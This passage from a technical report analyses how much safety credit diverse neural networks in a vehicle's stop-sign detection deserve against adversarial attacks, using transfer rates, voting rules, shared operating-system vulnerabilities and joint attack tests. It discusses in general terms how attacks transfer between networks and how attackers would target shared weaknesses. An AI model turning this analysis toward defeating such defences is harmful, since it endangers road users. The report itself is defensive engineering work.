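*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in protection systems that shut a plant down when any one of n channels demands it. An attacker can cause a needless shutdown by breaching one channel, but has to breach all n to prevent a necessary one.

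The table applies OPS's average transfer rates to the three voting rules. It uses the untargeted rates for hiding a sign and the targeted rates for creating a false one. For simplicity, we assume the attack always fools the network it was made on.

| Voting rule | Hides a sign, 4/255 | Hides a sign, 16/255 | Creates a false sign, 4/255 | Creates a false sign, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 14% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
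| Two-out-of-two | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Two-out-of-three | 27% | 92% | 0.6% | 22% |

No voting rule protects well against both hidden signs and false ones. Two-out-of-three voting, the usual compromise for hardware, is worse than one-out-of-two at keeping a sign visible, because the attack can succeed by transferring to either of two other networks. The bottom row assumes that the attack transfers to each of them independently. If it always fooled both or neither, two-out-of-three voting would do as well as one-out-of-two against hidden signs and as well as two-out-of-two against false ones.

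Each extra design also gives an attacker another target. Gashi and colleagues consider a buyer choosing among products that seem equally good, though some have a serious flaw known only to attackers. If one of five products is flawed, a buyer of a single product has a 20% chance of picking it. A buyer of two different products has a 40% chance of including it, but cannot end up with two flawed products. If a vehicle brakes when either of two different networks reports a sign, diversity would then make it easier for an attacker to cause a sudden stop but harder to make the vehicle miss a sign.

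### Shared vulnerabilities in operating systems

Operating systems provide the closest thing to a field record of diversity under attack. In *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance*, Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues (2008) used a US government vulnerability database to estimate β, the share of one system's known vulnerabilities that also affect another, for each pair of seven systems. The two systems in a pair can have different values of β because one may have more vulnerabilities in total. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for 1999 to 2007.

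| Pair | Shared vulnerabilities | Share of the first system's total | Share of the second system's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 45 | 34% | 20% |
| NetBSD and OpenBSD | 33 | 27% | 25% |
| FreeBSD and Solaris | 18 | 8% | 4% |
| FreeBSD and Linux | 11 | 5% | 3% |
| Linux and Windows 2000 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The three BSD systems descend from the same code, and pairs of them share far more vulnerabilities than other pairs do. For most pairs β was 10% or less, and Bessani and colleagues infer from this that running two different systems would cut successful intrusions about tenfold.

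The inference assumes that attackers exploit shared vulnerabilities no more often than others. This is reasonable for intruders who attack whatever they come across, but someone who wants to bring down both systems would target the shared vulnerabilities and would need only one. Only 3 of Linux's 437 vulnerabilities also affected Windows 2000, but against an attacker who knew one of them, two systems would be no safer than one.

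*OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) extended the count to eleven operating systems and the years 1994 to 2010. Excluding vulnerabilities in applications, over half of the 55 pairs shared at most one that was remotely exploitable. But one vulnerability from 2008 affected nine of the eleven systems. It was in the design of TCP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data reliably, so writing the code separately gave no protection. The vehicle's networks share a task much as these systems shared TCP's design.

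The study also gives the best evidence that measuring diversity is worthwhile. Garcia and colleagues used the records up to 2005 to select four systems with few vulnerabilities in common. From 2006 to 2010, only one new vulnerability affected more than one of the four. Four copies of Debian, the system with the fewest vulnerabilities in the earlier period, would have shared nine.

These are counts of vulnerabilities, not intrusions, as both papers acknowledge. Neural networks are also harder to compare in this way. A software vulnerability is a particular mistake that the vendor can correct, but small changes can fool an ordinary network on almost any image, so there is no list of flaws to compare. The closest equivalent is the transfer rate. Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, argue that any measure of diversity for security should depend on how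 far attackers can reuse a single exploit across different versions of a program. The transfer rate measures this for networks.

Coffman and Gearhart tested this with compilers that translate one program into many variants. Attackers often build an exploit by chaining snippets of code already in the program, so they counted the snippets that stayed in the same place across variants. When the compiler shuffled the order of the functions, 26% survived across two variants and about 8% across larger groups. A typical exploit uses only 10 to 20 different snippets, so an overlap of a few per cent may be enough for an attack, depending on which snippets survive.

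### Credit for nothing, or credit for a failed attack

The most cautious position is to give diversity no credit against attackers. The engineer sets τ to 1, keeps whatever credit the evidence supports for ordinary failures, and relies on other measures to stop attacks. In the example, that means planning for 120 joint misses in a million instead of 34. This position requires no judgement about the attacker's knowledge, and it fits the record of ensemble defences that looked robust until someone designed an attack for them.

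Giving diversity zero credit would rate two copies of one network the same as a carefully chosen diverse pair. The engineer would then have no reason to prefer the diverse pair, although an outsider with one source model may find it much harder to defeat. The published sticker attacks also failed in 28 of 30 combinations on production cars. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the benefit of a second channel depends on the threat, contrary to the common argument that an attacker who can defeat one channel will have no trouble with two. Redundancy multiplies the attacker's work by N if each of N servers has a separate password to guess, but it adds almost nothing if all the servers contain the same back door, which is what zero credit assumes about every attack.

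A second approach is to measure the credit with a joint attack. A team attacks both channels together and uses the rate at which both fail as τ. If a single network fails on 98% of altered signs and both channels fail on 60%, diversity has removed about two fifths of the successful attacks. This is the most direct of the four approaches because it tests the pair itself, so the engineer does not have to guess the combined effect of measured differences between the channels.

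A joint attack test gives only a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve. A real attacker may succeed where the test team failed, as Tramèr and colleagues did against published defences. A successful joint attack is therefore good grounds for refusing diversity credit, but a failed one is much weaker grounds for granting it. A failed attack counts for somewhat more if an independent team makes it, has full access to both networks and first shows that its method can defeat each channel separately.

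### Credit as extra work for the attacker

Gashi and colleagues express the benefit of diversity as extra effort. They studied a motor controller that exchanges encrypted messages over three channels and acts on the majority. An attacker who wants to forge commands has to find the encryption keys for two channels. Let e be the share of all possible keys that the attacker can afford to try. If the channels share one key, the attacker succeeds with probability e. If each has its own key, the best strategy is to search for one key and then use any remaining effort on a second, which succeeds with probability

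P(both keys) ≈ e²/2

For a 10% chance of success, an attacker must try 10% of the keys in the first case and 45% in the second, about 4.5 times as many. The ratio is ten for a 2% chance but only two for certainty. Diversity therefore helps most where a single channel is hard to break. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys add very little strength to a weak channel.

An ordinary neural network is a weak channel by this standard, since a white-box attack fools it nearly every time. The formula also assumes that finding one key gives no help with the next, and Gashi and colleagues warn that other cases would need a different model. Transfer is one of those cases. Suppose success against the first channel carries over to the second with probability τ, and otherwise the attacker has to start again. Then

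P(both) ≈ τe + (1 − τ)e²/2

If e is 10%, the attacker succeeds 0.5% of the time without transfer, 1.9% of the time with a transfer rate τ of 14.3%, and 7.3% of the time with τ at 71.9%. At the highest transfer rate, the second channel adds little protection.

Diversity still gives some protection. An attacker who needs both networks has to get hold of them, perhaps by taking apart a car, and a larger change to the sign is easier for people to notice. But much of the work only has to be done once. Coffman and Gearhart expect each further attack to take less effort as attackers learn what the variants have in common, until diversity adds nothing. That point could come quickly with stop signs, because someone who has designed one sticker that works can print a hundred copies.

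### Credit only for different sensing principles

The last position gives credit only to channels that measure different physical quantities, which already scores highest among the IEC checklist's diversity questions for sensors. A sticker is then no longer enough, because the attacker has to build an object that misleads both sensors and place it where both will respond to it.

Cao et al. and Zhu et al. built such objects, but with full knowledge of the systems they attacked. Different sensors therefore make these objects harder to build, but not impossible. The diversity credit would also be wrong for vehicles in which one network combines the sensors and depends mainly on the camera.

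Lidar and radar are little help in reading stop signs, so a stored map of known signs might be a better second channel. A sticker on a sign doesn't change the map, so the map would be strong where the camera is weak, as Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity requires. The map would miss temporary signs and go out of date. An attacker might also try to corrupt the map data, but that is a different attack from altering a sign.

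Of the four, the joint attack is the best basis for a number, provided that engineers use it only to limit the credit and treat a failed attack with suspicion. If nobody has tried a joint attack, zero credit is the safer default. Extra effort and different sensors are reasons to prefer one design to another, but neither justifies a particular value of τ by itself.

### Questions for a checklist about networks

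None of the checklists examined earlier includes a question about what two neural networks have in common. The questions below are inferred from the experiments in this report. No standards body has proposed them, and nobody has tested whether the answers predict joint failures.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did both networks start from the same pretrained model, or from models that had learned the same task? | Shared pretraining raised transfer between deepfake detectors by 9 or 21 percentage points, depending on the attack |
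| Did they learn from the same training images? | Shared training data raised it by 3 or 19 points |
| Do they have the same backbone? | A shared backbone raised it by 22 or 13 points, and two different backbones from one family by 4 or 7 |
| Did the developers harden both networks in the same way, and against how large a change? | Lightly hardened networks lost 80% of their correct answers to attacks made on one another, but 25% to attacks made on ordinary networks |
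| Do both channels filter the image first, and with what? | Images developed against one diffusion filter beat seven other filters 58% to 96% of the time |
| Has an independent team attacked both channels together, and how often did both fail? | It is the only one of these questions that measures joint failure directly |

Turning these answers into points and adding them up would be a mistake, because good answers in one group could then make up for poor answers in another, as they can on the IEC's list. Two teams' separate data and different backbones could outweigh a test in which one altered sign had fooled both of their networks. The last answer should instead set a minimum for τ. If a joint attack succeeds on 60% of signs, τ is at least 60%, however different the networks look on paper. The other questions are more useful when engineers are choosing a pair of networks, and later when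 testers are deciding which source models to try.

An engineer should also record the perturbation budget, the attack method, how much the testers knew, and whether they used printed signs or only digital images, because the result depends heavily on these details. Retraining either network creates a new pair, so the team would have to repeat the joint attack after every software update that changes one of them.
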